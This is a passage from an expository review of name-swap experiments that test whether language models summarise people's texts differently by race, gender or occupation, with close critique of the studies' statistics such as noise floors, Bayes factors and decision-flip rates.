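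The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because their summaries included more of what speakers from those parties said. The analysis allowed for speaking order but not for the length or content of the speeches, so differences in the speeches themselves might explain the result. Phi-4 showed a similar preference, but only when it summarised each speech separately. Otherwise, it ignored so many speakers from every party that the researchers could not detect a difference between parties.

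## Attaching different names to the same text

Rewriting a document changes the pronouns and titles along with the name, and a model may react to any of them. A researcher can instead leave the text unchanged and attach different names to it. Economists had already tested employers this way, by sending out equally good job applications under different names. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known 2004 experiment that found a 50% gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants, and applies the same method to summaries of public comments on US regulations.

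### What a name signals

Researchers often choose names from population records. Kim and colleagues took first names from a published database and surnames from the US census, and looked for names where more than 80% of the people who have them belong to the intended racial group. Few surnames meet this threshold for Black Americans, so the researchers made an exception for Jefferson (74.2%), the next highest after Washington (87.5%). These were the only two surnames they gave to Black people in the test, and both belonged to early American presidents.

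These percentages describe who has a name, but readers may interpret it differently. Kim and colleagues point out that even if 85% of people called Connor are white, readers may not guess "white" 85% of the time. A language model has its own associations, so a tester could prompt it beforehand for the race and gender it associates with each name. Huijzer and Chen did something similar when they had GPT-4o produce four traditional names for each combination of gender and background. GPT-4o probably associates those names with the intended groups, but GPT-3.5, the other model they tested, might not.

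Names also signal things other than race and gender. Susan peaked in popularity among American girls born in the 1950s and Tamika among those born in the 1970s, so Susan Murphy may seem older than Tamika Jefferson. Parents with different levels of education tend to favour different names, so a name can also suggest class. Phuong Nguyen, unlike Mary Miller, might suggest an immigrant. If a summary changes with the name, any of these could be the reason.

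A model may even react to a name simply as a string of letters. Jia, Tang and Zhu (2023), in *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues*, trained the older summariser BART on everyday conversations and then switched the speakers' names. About 74% of the summaries changed, and the content differed in 70% of those. BART chose its words by a fixed search rather than at random, so the new names must have caused the changes.

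Names that are also ordinary words or places, such as June and Florida, usually gave the worst results, even compared with very rare names. Jia and colleagues also compared the 50 most common names from each of four racial groups. The summaries matched human-written ones least closely when the speakers had Asian names. Replacing every name with a label like "Speaker1" stopped names from affecting the summaries but made the summaries worse.

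BART is far weaker than current models, and the 74% figure can't be used to predict how they behave. The study is still a useful warning that different results for two names do not necessarily reflect a difference in how a model treats two races.

### Decisions made from masked summaries

Huijzer and Chen worked with the Dutch agency for employment and social security, where a summary of someone's request could influence a decision about it. They combined 70 requests with 36 imaginary applicants, aged 25, 45 or 65, and either stated each applicant's gender and background or implied them with a name. They used 176,400 prompts for summaries, in English and Dutch and with seven versions of the instructions. One seventh of the prompts (25,200) used the ordinary instruction, and the rest tested ways to reduce bias, such as telling the model to ignore demographics.

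Each model summarised every prompt twice, then decided on the request from the masked summary. Masking is necessary because the decision can introduce a bias of its own. If "African-American" remained in a summary, GPT-4o might approve the request because of that word, even if the summary was otherwise the same as those for other groups. Once the word is gone, a difference in decisions between groups should come from the content or wording of the summaries, provided the masking script has not missed any cues.

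The table shows, in log-odds, how GPT-4o's decisions in English differed between groups. The comparison groups are European-Americans, men and 65-year-olds.

| Applicant | Full text, group stated | Masked summary, group stated | Full text, name only | Masked summary, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.327 | −0.001 | 0.157 | −0.013 |
| Moroccan | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.206 | 0.040 |
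| Woman | 0.107 | −0.003 | 0.007 | −0.010 |
| Aged 25 | 0.235 | 0.011 | 0.248 | −0.001 |

A value of 0.327 means the odds of a yes were 39% higher. That preference disappeared when GPT-4o decided from masked summaries. Across both models, both languages and both kinds of cue, Huijzer and Chen report only one significant difference among 64 comparisons. Chance would produce about three at the 5% level, and they acknowledge that the one they found may be due to chance.

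The paper also gives conflicting accounts of a difference that favoured 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. According to the results section, it appeared when the cues were implicit, but according to the conclusion, it appeared when they were explicit. The coefficients are 0.049 with names and 0.081 with statements. Neither account explains why a larger coefficient for 45-year-olds, 0.102 with names, was not significant. The names were meant to convey only gender and background, so the prompts probably stated the age in both conditions.

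The lack of bias in the summaries is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because summarising and masking changed the decisions for everyone. For a typical English request from a 65-year-old European-American man, the estimated probability that GPT-4o would say yes was 88% with the full text and 49% with the masked summary. The summaries may have left out the question or an argument that had decided the answer. Changes this large would make a small difference between groups hard to detect. The Dutch result is stronger evidence, because the probability fell only from 88% to 80% and the differences between groups were still small.

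Many of the requests were also too one-sided for this test. Depending on the model, language and type of cue, only 10 to 29 of the 70 had an average probability of a yes between 5% and 95% when the model read the full text. If an applicant's case for a mortgage is overwhelming, a summary can leave out one strength without affecting the answer. The method works best for finding omissions that would change a close decision.

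### Public comments under sixteen names

US agencies must consider substantive public comments on proposed regulations. Some proposals attract tens of thousands of comments, and agencies have begun to use AI to process them. To test whether a model would summarise everyone's comments in the same way, Kim and colleagues took 182 comments on two environmental proposals and removed identifying details. They added an opening sentence, such as "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor", and a signature.

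The researchers used 16 names, two for each combination of four races and two genders. They paired each name with two jobs, street vendor and financial analyst, to make 32 identities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every version, producing about 46,500 summaries, plus a baseline summary of each comment without an identity. The newest model was Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they could not set the temperature of those models to zero.

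They gave each summary four scores and subtracted the baseline summary's score from each:

- **Similarity** compares the embedding of the summary with that of the original comment.
- **Sentiment** comes from SiEBERT, which Rickman also used, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- **Length** is the number of words in the summary divided by the number in the comment.
- **Reading level** estimates the US school grade needed to understand the summary.

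A mixed-effects regression like Rickman's then separated the influences on each change in score, $\Delta$:

$$\Delta=\beta_0+\text{race}+\text{gender}+(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\text{job}+u_{\text{comment}}+v_{\text{model}}+w_{\text{name}}+\varepsilon$$

The terms $u$, $v$ and $w$ are random effects, which allow each comment, model and name to have its own typical change.

Kim and colleagues conclude that gender had no effect and that the apparent effects of race came from particular names. Only the job consistently changed the summaries:

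| Measure | Street vendor minus financial analyst | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | −0.010 | below 0.001 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁶ |
| Sentiment | +0.028 | below 0.001 | 23 |
| Length | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| Reading level | −0.71 grades | below 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁴⁴ |

### What two names per group can establish

The random effect for names treats the 16 names as a sample from all the names the researchers could have used. A difference between races is then significant only if it is large compared with the differences between names of the same race and gender. More comments make the estimate for each name more precise but don't add names, so the test of whether race affected similarity had only 8 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information available to judge the variation). The test of occupation had 46,323 because every name appeared with both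 jobs.

The published coefficients make it possible to calculate how each name affected similarity. These are the results relative to the average of all 16 names:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | Michael Miller +0.012, John Murphy +0.007 | Susan Murphy +0.006, Mary Miller +0.001 |
| Black | Darnell Washington +0.019, Jermaine Jefferson −0.011 | Latoya Washington −0.004, Tamika Jefferson −0.008 |
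| Hispanic | Jose Garcia +0.005, Juan Rodriguez +0.005 | Blanca Rodriguez +0.005, Luz Garcia −0.004 |
| Asian | Hung Nguyen 0.000, Minh Kim −0.012 | Phuong Nguyen −0.003, Thuy Kim −0.019 |

The gap between Darnell Washington and Jermaine Jefferson is 0.030, three times the gap between the two jobs. A study that used only Darnell Washington would find that models summarise Black men's comments more faithfully than white men's, and one that used only Jermaine Jefferson would find the opposite. The surname may explain the gap, since Latoya Washington also scored higher than Tamika Jefferson. If a summary repeats the commenter's name, the word "Washington" might make it look more similar to a comment about federal regulation.

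In the table, women's names had lower average similarity than men's in all four racial groups. The average gap was 0.0065, about two thirds of the gap between the jobs. It was not significant (p = 0.21), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (women minus men) runs from about −0.017 to 0.004. This range includes both no gender effect and one larger than the effect of occupation, so "no effect" is too strong a conclusion.

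In a smaller test on 25 comments, the researchers asked for summaries of 100 words or less. The reading level of these summaries differed significantly by both race and gender, although, judging by the p-values, it seems this analysis did not account for the differences between names.

The results for individual names also count against the claim that particular names explain the race effects. Race significantly affected only sentiment and length. Summaries under Asian names averaged 0.034 more positive than those under white names, and their length ratio was 0.006 lower. Both differences are slightly larger than the corresponding effects of occupation. On these two measures, names within a group varied so little that the researchers had to drop the random effect for names. Names clearly differed on similarity, but race had no significant effect there. A better reason to doubt the race effects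 is that they did not recur when the researchers changed the prompt, though those tests used only 25 comments and could have missed small effects.

As further evidence, Kim and colleagues report that most coefficients for race and gender changed greatly when they replaced the random effect with a separate coefficient for each name, while the coefficient for occupation did not change. Both results follow from the design. In the new analysis, the coefficient for Black names compares only Tamika Jefferson with Susan Murphy, so it naturally differs from a comparison of group averages. The coefficient for occupation could hardly change, because each name appeared equally often with both jobs. Its stability therefore does not show that occupation had the same effect under every name, and an exploratory test found that the effect of occupation on similarity differed between racial groups.

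The researchers' pilot study used about 25 names per group but only four comments. Its results varied by model. Black names changed the summaries more than white names did with Llama 3 70B, but less with Claude 3 Haiku. Averaged over the models, Asian names changed the summaries most, which fits the older result for BART.

In the main study, the researchers used fewer names so that they could include more comments, although they note that methodologists often recommend 30 to 50 names for estimating this kind of variation. They could have included many names and many comments at almost no extra cost by drawing a different set of names for each comment from a pool of 200.

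### When a Bayes factor favours no effect

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent, since the study may have been too small to detect it. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data support a model with the effect and a model without it. They counted a factor of 3 or more as evidence for an effect and a factor of 1/3 or less as evidence against one. The factor for an effect of gender on similarity was 0.0000000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence against such an effect.

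The researchers used an approximation that penalises a model for each coefficient it adds. With one extra coefficient, it is:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}\approx\frac{L_1}{L_0}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$L_1$ and $L_0$ measure how well the data fit the best version of the model with and without the effect, respectively, and $n$ is the number of observations. With 46,528 summaries, each extra coefficient divides the Bayes factor by 216. That is reasonable for occupation, which varies within every name. But gender varies only between the 16 names, and if $n$ were 16, each extra coefficient would divide the Bayes factor by 4.

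The published Bayes factor for gender seems to include gender's three interactions with race, so it includes four penalties. For gender alone, the published figures imply a Bayes factor of about 0.02, or 45 to 1 against an effect. With a penalty based on 16 names, it would be about 1.2, which favours neither side. The overwhelming evidence against a gender effect therefore comes mostly from treating thousands of summaries as independent evidence about men's and women's names.

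A large sample can also make a p-value and a Bayes factor disagree. The effect of occupation on length was significant (p = 0.008), but its Bayes factor was 0.16. Kim and colleagues call this inconclusive, although by their own threshold it is evidence against an effect. The label hardly matters in practice, because the estimated difference is one word for a 300-word comment.

### The job title in the summary

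The evidence that occupation affects similarity and reading level is much stronger. Both effects appeared under all three prompts and for both environmental proposals, and all eight models' summaries scored lower on similarity for the street vendor. Kim and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a loss of meaning, but a summary could score lower simply because it mentions the job.

The researchers removed identifying details from the original comments, but they describe no masking of the summaries. Both of the printed street vendor summaries contain the words "street vendor". In a comment on the cost of a power plant regulation, "financial analyst" is closer to the subject than "street vendor" is, so two summaries with exactly the same arguments could receive different similarity scores. Adding any name and job lowered similarity by an average of 0.037 compared with the baseline, as one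 would expect if the summaries used some of their words to introduce the commenter.

The results for the two Claude models fit this explanation less well. Adding an identity barely changed the average similarity for these models, yet they had the largest gap between the jobs, at about 0.013. They may also have changed something else about the summaries.

The difference in reading level is easier to explain. The standard formula for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which the researchers used, is:

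$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. In a 50-word summary that mentions the job once, changing "financial analyst" to "street vendor" lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 11.8 × 3/50, or 0.71. Kim and colleagues found the same average difference, so the models may not have simplified anything else. In a 100-word summary, one mention would account for half of that difference.

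The same arithmetic could also explain why they found wider gaps in similarity and reading level for poorly written comments. If those comments were shorter, their summaries probably were too, and two words make more difference in a short text.

The study's most striking example is also ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised one submission in detail when no identity was attached, but when the writer was "Mary Miller, a street vendor", it wrote "No further substantive feedback was provided". Kim and colleagues interpret this as dismissing substantive content. The submission was a page from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, announcing a review of the risks of certain chemicals. The model may have treated the notice as someone else's writing and Mary Miller's introduction as her only contribution. The researchers do not print the summary for a financial analyst, so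 it is unclear whether the job affected the summary.

Masking the names and job titles in all the summaries and scoring them again would settle much of this. A more direct test would be to list the arguments in each comment and check which ones appear in each summary. If the summaries omitted street vendors' arguments more often, that would be a real loss even if the change in similarity were small.

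The researchers are careful not to treat Darnell Washington as a stand-in for all Black men, but they base their conclusion about socioeconomic status on one pair of job titles. They chose the titles because the jobs differ greatly in prestige, with scores of 67 and 22, and have no obvious connection to environmental policy. Still, a financial analyst might seem better qualified to comment on what a regulation will cost. Kim and colleagues recommend testing jobs at several levels of prestige. Testing several jobs at each level would also show whether models react to status or to particular words.

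If models treat people differently because of their apparent class, a name that suggests both class and race could produce what looks like racial bias.

### Names and ways of speaking

A name is a small cue compared with everything a person reveals by talking. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues tested both cues in job interviews, but had models score the candidates rather than summarise their answers. They recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each candidate on scales from 1 to 5.

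The Indian candidates scored lower on employability, the impression they made and storytelling. With GPT-4o they also scored lower on self-promotion. After allowing for differences in vocabulary, sentence length, readability and confident language, the UK group still scored 0.44 points higher for employability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

Rao and colleagues then took 50 of the Indian transcripts and gave each one eight names, which varied by gender, region (North or South India) and caste. Region and caste made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores. Gender had small effects on two of the four ratings (p-values of about 0.03), but follow-up comparisons did not confirm these effects.

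A test that used only names would have found almost no difference, even though the same model gave the Indian and UK participants very different scores. The gap in scores is not necessarily bias, because the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. Automatic transcription can also be less accurate for Indian accents.

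To separate the way people speak from the quality of their answers, researchers would need the same answers in Indian and British English, like the paired texts Deas and colleagues collected for African American English. They could then ask a model for summaries as well as scores. The result for names is also incomplete, because Rao and colleagues did not report whether GPT-4o recognised the caste or region each name was meant to signal.

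### Does judging produce more bias than summarising?

Kim and colleagues suggest that gender stereotypes may influence models more when they score, rank or recommend people than when they summarise. The contrast Huijzer and Chen found between models' decisions and their summaries seems to support this.

However, the test of summaries was less sensitive than the test of decisions. For decisions, the researchers could read the probability of a yes from the model, and it hardly varied between runs. For summaries, they had to generate a text by random sampling, mask it and ask for a decision, and each step could hide a small bias. The requests also averaged only 120 words, which left little to omit. Gemma showed a clear gender difference when it summarised care records of 200 to 500 words, and a model has to leave out far more when it summarises a life story of 3,000 words.

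Judging doesn't always produce bias either. GPT-4o's decisions in English barely differed between men's and women's names, and names had little effect on its interview scores. The kind of cue and the particular model seem to matter as much as the task.

Researchers could check whether the summary test detects bias by introducing one deliberately, as Steen and Markert did with their own test. They could instruct a model to play down women's strengths and see whether decisions based on the masked summaries become less favourable to women.

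Testers should also repeat the decisions with unmasked summaries. Masking shows whether the summary itself is biased, but in ordinary use the name or group often stays in the text. A model could summarise two applicants' requests equally well and still favour one of them when making a decision from the summaries.

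## Separating the effect of a name from random variation

A model's summaries of the same résumé will usually differ when the name is changed, but they can also differ when the name stays the same. A difference between names is therefore evidence of an effect only if it is larger or more consistent than the differences between summaries written under the same name.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much summaries of the same input differ when only the random seed changes. Setting the temperature to zero lowers it, because the model then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Some variation can remain because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

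*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which a language model adds numbers can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. A different order can slightly change how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the summary may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that the same question could get different answers even with greedy decoding. Calculating with more digits almost eliminated these differences.

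Random variation is sometimes small compared with the differences under study, but researchers have to measure it to know. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's answers varied 5 to 18 times less between runs than between types of demographic cue.

### Shuffling the names

A paired permutation test checks whether a difference between names is more consistent than chance would produce. Suppose a model summarises five résumés under names A and B, and A's summaries are longer by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 words. If the names made no difference, each pair's labels could just as easily have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of that pair's difference. Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, only the original and the one with every pair swapped give a total difference of 12 words in either direction, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

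The pairing means that the test compares each résumé only with itself, so it doesn't matter that some résumés are longer than others. With thousands of résumés there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher tries a random selection of $B$ shuffles:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{1+B}$$

This version of the test can miss large effects that cancel out. If A's summaries were 20 words longer for half the résumés and 20 words shorter for the other half, the total difference would be zero.

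Repeated runs make it possible to separate the effect of an edit from random variation. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 100 medical cases, and ten more after editing the case. They pooled the 20 answers, repeatedly divided them at random into two sets of ten, and checked how often the random sets differed as much as the real ones. Swapping the patient's gender changed a small and a large Llama model's answers about whether patients could manage at home by almost the same amount, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was significant only for the large model, because its noise floor (the difference expected from random variation alone) was less than half as high. A model with more consistent answers can therefore seem more biased even if the swap changes its answers no more.

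### Nearly a million résumé summaries

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured how names affect résumé summaries. They built artificial résumés from realistic career histories and the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of what each job involves. They varied the tasks listed under each job to make 5,118 versions of 1,073 résumés. They paired each version with three real job adverts and eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Four models summarised every combination twice, using greedy decoding with two different seeds, which produced 982,656 summaries (5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2).

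The four models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Under the prompt, each summary had to contain three factual sentences based only on the résumé and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience fitted the job. It also had to leave out the name and use neutral pronouns. The models almost always did this, so names and pronouns did not need to be masked in the summaries.

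On average, the name made almost no difference. The largest gap in length between any two of the eight groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.71 tokens across the models, for summaries that averaged 85 to 119 tokens. The largest gap in sentiment was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even so, the length gaps were statistically significant for all four models, and the sentiment gaps were significant for two of them.

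Such small gaps can be significant because the sample is so large. A paired t-test divides the average difference $\bar{d}$ by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the average difference is 0.23 tokens and the standard deviation is 10. With 500 pairs, $t$ is 0.5, below the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 29,000 pairs, roughly the number this study has for each model, $t$ is 3.9. The average difference is the same in both cases, a fraction of a word. A p-value indicates how surprising a difference would be if names had no effect, so a researcher must look at the size of the difference to judge whether a recruiter would notice it.

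### Did the facts stay the same?

Nghiem and colleagues checked the factual sentences with MiniCheck, a program that estimates the probability that a source supports a sentence. For the first sentence, the highest and lowest estimates among the eight names differed by 0.02 to 0.07 on average. For the third, the gap was 0.09 to 0.15 in the open models and 0.30 in GPT-4o-mini. Most estimates stayed above 0.5, the level at which MiniCheck counts a sentence as supported. One of the researchers reread 50 third sentences with low estimates and found invented content in only three.

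The facts in the summaries were therefore mostly correct whatever the name, but the models may still have chosen different facts for different names. Every résumé lists at least eight tasks, and a three-sentence summary cannot cover them all in detail. The only check on which facts the models chose was a classifier that labelled each sentence as describing analytical, managerial, operational or social work. The share of sentences in each category differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between groups. But if a model mentioned that one applicant had led a project and only that another had scheduled shifts, the classifier could count both sentences as managerial.

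The study's own figures on wording suggest that the factual sentences did change. The researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They then subtracted the similarity between seeds from the similarity between names:

| Model | Third factual sentence | Evaluative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.010 | −0.004 |
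| Llama | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| Gemma | −0.056 | −0.052 |
| Qwen | −0.070 | −0.050 |

In all four models, changing the name altered the wording of the third factual sentence at least as much as the wording of the evaluative one. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that name effects arise mainly from evaluative framing. The table does not refute this, since different words can report the same task. Listing the tasks each summary mentions would test the conclusion better.

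### Large changes in the evaluative sentence

The researchers scored each evaluative sentence for agency and subjectivity. The agency score is a classifier's estimate of how likely the sentence is to portray the applicant as active and self-directed. The subjectivity score is based on a list of words that express opinions.

They then looked for unusually large changes. For each model, they took the differences between summaries with the same name but different seeds, and found the value that 95% of those differences did not exceed. By definition, about 5% of seed swaps exceed this threshold. If names had no effect, about 5% of name swaps should exceed it too. The across/within ratio compares the two:

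$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of name swaps above the threshold}}{\text{share of seed swaps above the threshold}}$$

For Gemma, the agency threshold was 0.169. When an Asian man's name replaced a white woman's, or the reverse, 9.7% of the changes exceeded it, so the ratio was 1.93. The table gives the agency results for each model, using the pair of groups with the highest ratio:

| Model | Average change, seed swap | Average change, name swap | Threshold | Ratio |
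|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.327 | 1.06 |
| Qwen | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.282 | 1.51 |
| Llama | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.227 | 1.76 |
| Gemma | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.169 | 1.93 |

GPT-4o-mini's agency scores changed more than any other model's, on average, when the name changed. But they changed almost as much when the name stayed the same, so its ratio is low. Judging by the ratios, names affected the open models but barely affected GPT-4o-mini.

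The open models' high ratios come partly from their low noise floors. The researchers ran these models on their own hardware with greedy decoding, so the seed had little effect. Gemma's agency score was identical under both seeds 77% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini. With so little noise, almost any edit to the prompt would stand out. At the higher temperatures many people use, swapping the seed would change Gemma's results more, and its ratio would probably fall.

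A large change in score also does not always reflect a large change in framing. In one pair of Llama summaries for a chief executive's job, the sentence under an Asian woman's name mentioned "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" and scored 0.08 for agency. The sentence under a Black man's name listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored 0.90. Few readers would see such a large difference between them, and the woman's sentence arguably describes the more active person. In another pair, subjectivity rose from 0 to 1 mainly because one sentence ended by calling the applicant's skills "key responsibilities of the role".

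### When a new name changes the decision

To see whether these changes could affect hiring, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma play a hiring manager. The models scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10 after reading either the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone, or the full summary. Each test used 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in the name.

The decision-flip rate is the chance that two of the eight names, picked at random, would lead to different decisions. Eight names form 28 pairs. If $k$ names reach the pass mark, the number of pairs with one pass and one fail is $k(8-k)$:

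$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

If only one name passes, the rate is 1 × 7/28, or 25%. If four pass, it is 4 × 4/28, or 57%, the highest possible. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it is zero. These are the averages for summaries that Gemma wrote, with a pass mark of 6:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini: gap of 2+ points | GPT-4o-mini: flip rate | Gemma: gap of 2+ points | Gemma: flip rate |
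|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The columns headed "gap of 2+ points" give the share of sets in which the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. An average flip rate of 5.6% could mean that one name had a different result from the other seven in 22% of sets, and that all eight names had the same result in the rest.

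Decisions were clearly least stable when the judge read only the evaluative sentence. This is partly expected, because changing a few words matters more when there is nothing else to read. Decisions based on the full summaries were about as stable as those based on the résumés, with fewer flips when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and more when Gemma was. Recruiters would normally see the whole summary, so the results give only limited support to the paper's claim that summaries make hiring less stable.

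The evaluative sentence seemed to influence judgements of the full summary. Nghiem and colleagues looked separately at the tenth of sets in which the sentence's agency varied most. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed by at least two points in 15.2% of those sets when it read the full summaries, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumés.

The researchers do not report comparable figures for eight summaries that all had the same name. Some of the flips would probably have happened even without a change of name, because the summariser or the judge varied between runs.

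### Different scores, but no favoured group

When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, it gave some groups slightly higher scores than others, with average fit ranging from 5.50 for white men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. When it scored Gemma's full summaries instead, the averages for all eight groups were between 6.95 and 6.97. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that the summaries leave out the name, so it could not directly affect the scores.

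With the evaluative sentence alone, the averages ranged from 6.28 to 6.32. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o-mini's scores no longer differed significantly between groups, but its tables show significant differences in competence and agency for Gemma's sentences. This again shows that a very small difference can be significant with 40,000 scores in each test.

A model can give two names the same average score even when its decisions on individual résumés change with the name. Suppose it scores 100 résumés under names A and B, with a pass mark of 6. On ten résumés A gets 7 and B gets 5, on another ten the scores are reversed, and on the other 80 they are equal. An audit that compared averages would find no difference between the names, even though switching the name changes whether the applicant passes on 20 of the 100 résumés.

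Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. They found no group that received the highest or lowest score in a set unusually often. They argue that arbitrary treatment is a harm in itself, even if no group loses overall. An applicant who would have passed under another name can reasonably complain even if other members of the same group benefited.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found the same pattern when models scored résumés under Indian surnames. The type of surname had no significant overall association with the scores, but individual scores could differ greatly. For one senior legal job, the model Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55, although both had initially scored 88. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Several runs under each name are needed to tell how much of such a gap comes from the surname.

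### Bias or general unreliability?

Nghiem and colleagues also examined whether large name effects occurred in cases where changing only the seed also had a large effect. For each résumé and job, a model had written 16 summaries, one for each of the eight names under each of the two seeds. The researchers counted the set as unstable across names if any two names differed by more than the threshold, and as unstable across seeds if any name's two summaries did. Depending on the model and the score, 72% to 88% of the sets that were unstable across names were also unstable across seeds, compared with 18% to 21% of all sets.

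The researchers conclude that changing the name mostly amplifies differences in cases that are already fragile. But the method itself produces some of the overlap between sets that are unstable across seeds and sets that are unstable across names. Suppose 15 of the 16 summaries in a set have an agency score of 0.5 and the other has 0.9. That one summary makes the set unstable across seeds, because it differs from the other summary with the same name, and unstable across names, because it differs from the summaries under the seven other names.

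The published figures fit this explanation. For Gemma's agency scores, 26% of sets were unstable across names, and 82% of those were also unstable across seeds. Sets unstable across both therefore made up 21% of all sets. The total share unstable across seeds was also 21%, so practically every set that varied with the seed also varied with the name.

In the remaining 12% to 28% of the sets that were unstable across names, summaries for the same name stayed similar while summaries for different names diverged. These are the most plausible cases of a real name effect, but the cause may not be race or gender. With greedy decoding, a model often writes the same text twice for the same prompt, so its reaction to any small change in the input would look just as consistent.

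The overlap does not rule out bias in the fragile cases either. When a model is about equally likely to produce two wordings, the name might determine which one it writes, and that would be bias if the result went against one group more often. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence than the overlap. For the Gemma pair with the highest ratio, 4.6% of the name swaps changed agency sharply in one direction and 5.0% in the other. The study is good evidence that these models' evaluative sentences are unreliable, but weak evidence that the models treat any race or gender worse.

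Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could summarise a résumé twice under the same name and send unstable cases to a person, which they say would catch about three quarters of the high-risk cases. However, that figure relies on running all eight names twice. By definition, a single name exceeds the threshold in only about 5% of cases. Checking only the applicant's real name could therefore catch at most about a fifth of the 26% of Gemma's sets that were unstable across names.

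### Counting significant tests

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues measured bias in résumé summaries by counting how many statistical tests found a difference. They gave résumés the first names of Black and white men and women, all with the surname Williams. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised each résumé five times. The researchers scored the summaries on reading ease, reading time, sentiment, subjectivity and regard (how favourably a text portrays someone).

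The study used a separate paired t-test for each model, measure and pair of groups, at each combination of two temperatures, two lengths and two points of view (first or third person). That makes 960 tests, with 80 for race and 80 for gender in each model. Up to 20% of the tests showed a significant difference for race, compared with up to 3% for gender.

If the tests were uncorrected, it would be fair to compare these figures with the 5% of tests that would be significant by chance. The race result would then be four times the chance rate, and the gender result would be below it.

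But the reported figures already include a correction for the number of tests, so 5% is the wrong benchmark. For their main results, Seshadri and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, as Rickman did for the care records. With this method, for 16 of the 80 tests (20%) to be significant, the sixteenth smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05 × 16/80, or 0.01. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, to be significant.

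This method aims to keep false positives to an average of 5% or less of the significant results. If names had no effect, it would usually leave no significant tests, so even 3% of tests being significant is more than one would expect. The race result is therefore stronger evidence of some difference than a comparison with 5% would suggest.

The percentage still does not show how large or widespread the differences were. The 80 tests reuse the same résumés, so one difference can appear in many of them. Each measure accounts for 16 of the 80 tests, so if reading time differed in every setting and no other measure did, the result would be 20%.

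The tests do not establish Seshadri and colleagues' further claim that about 20% of candidates could be "depicted in less preferable ways". Each test compares averages over many résumés, so a significant result could come from a tiny difference in most summaries or a large difference in a few. The count also includes significant results regardless of which group scored better.

To check that their measures were relevant, the researchers asked six recruitment specialists to compare summaries that had been deliberately varied, for example in whether they gave figures for the applicant's achievements. Most of the specialists had preferences, and all five measures detected differences between the summaries. The measures can therefore detect changes that matter to recruiters, but a statistically significant difference in reading time may still be too small for anyone to notice.

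The 20% figure also seems to reflect more than the change of name. In their discussion, the researchers link it to résumés in which a model had added extracurricular activities to match the applicant's race and gender. For example, Latoya Williams's résumé listed mentoring for Black Girls Code, and Heather Williams's listed mentoring for Girls Who Code. Faithful summaries of the two résumés could therefore mention different organisations, which may explain some of the measured differences.

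### Comparing names within the same group

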